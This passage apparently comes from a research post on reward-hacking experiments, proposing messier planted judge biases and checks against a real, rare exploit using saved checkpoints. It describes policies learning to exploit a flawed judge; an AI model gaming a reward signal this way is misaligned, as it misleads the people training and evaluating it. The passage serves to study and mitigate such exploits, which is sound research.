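Experimenters can make planted biases more like natural flaws by making them messier. The judge could give the bonus only when a response combines two features, give it only some of the time, or give a larger bonus to wrong answers than to right ones. If the mitigations rank the same under the simple and messy versions, that ranking is more likely to hold for natural flaws.

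They could then check it against a real exploit. Su's setting suits this well because its questions have reference answers, so experimenters can measure quality without a judge. But the exploit is rare. If it appears in one run out of sixteen, an experimenter needs about 47 untreated runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting every arm from a checkpoint saved shortly before the exploit became frequent would probably make it appear in far more runs, though this would test only whether a remedy can stop an exploit that the policy is already close to finding.
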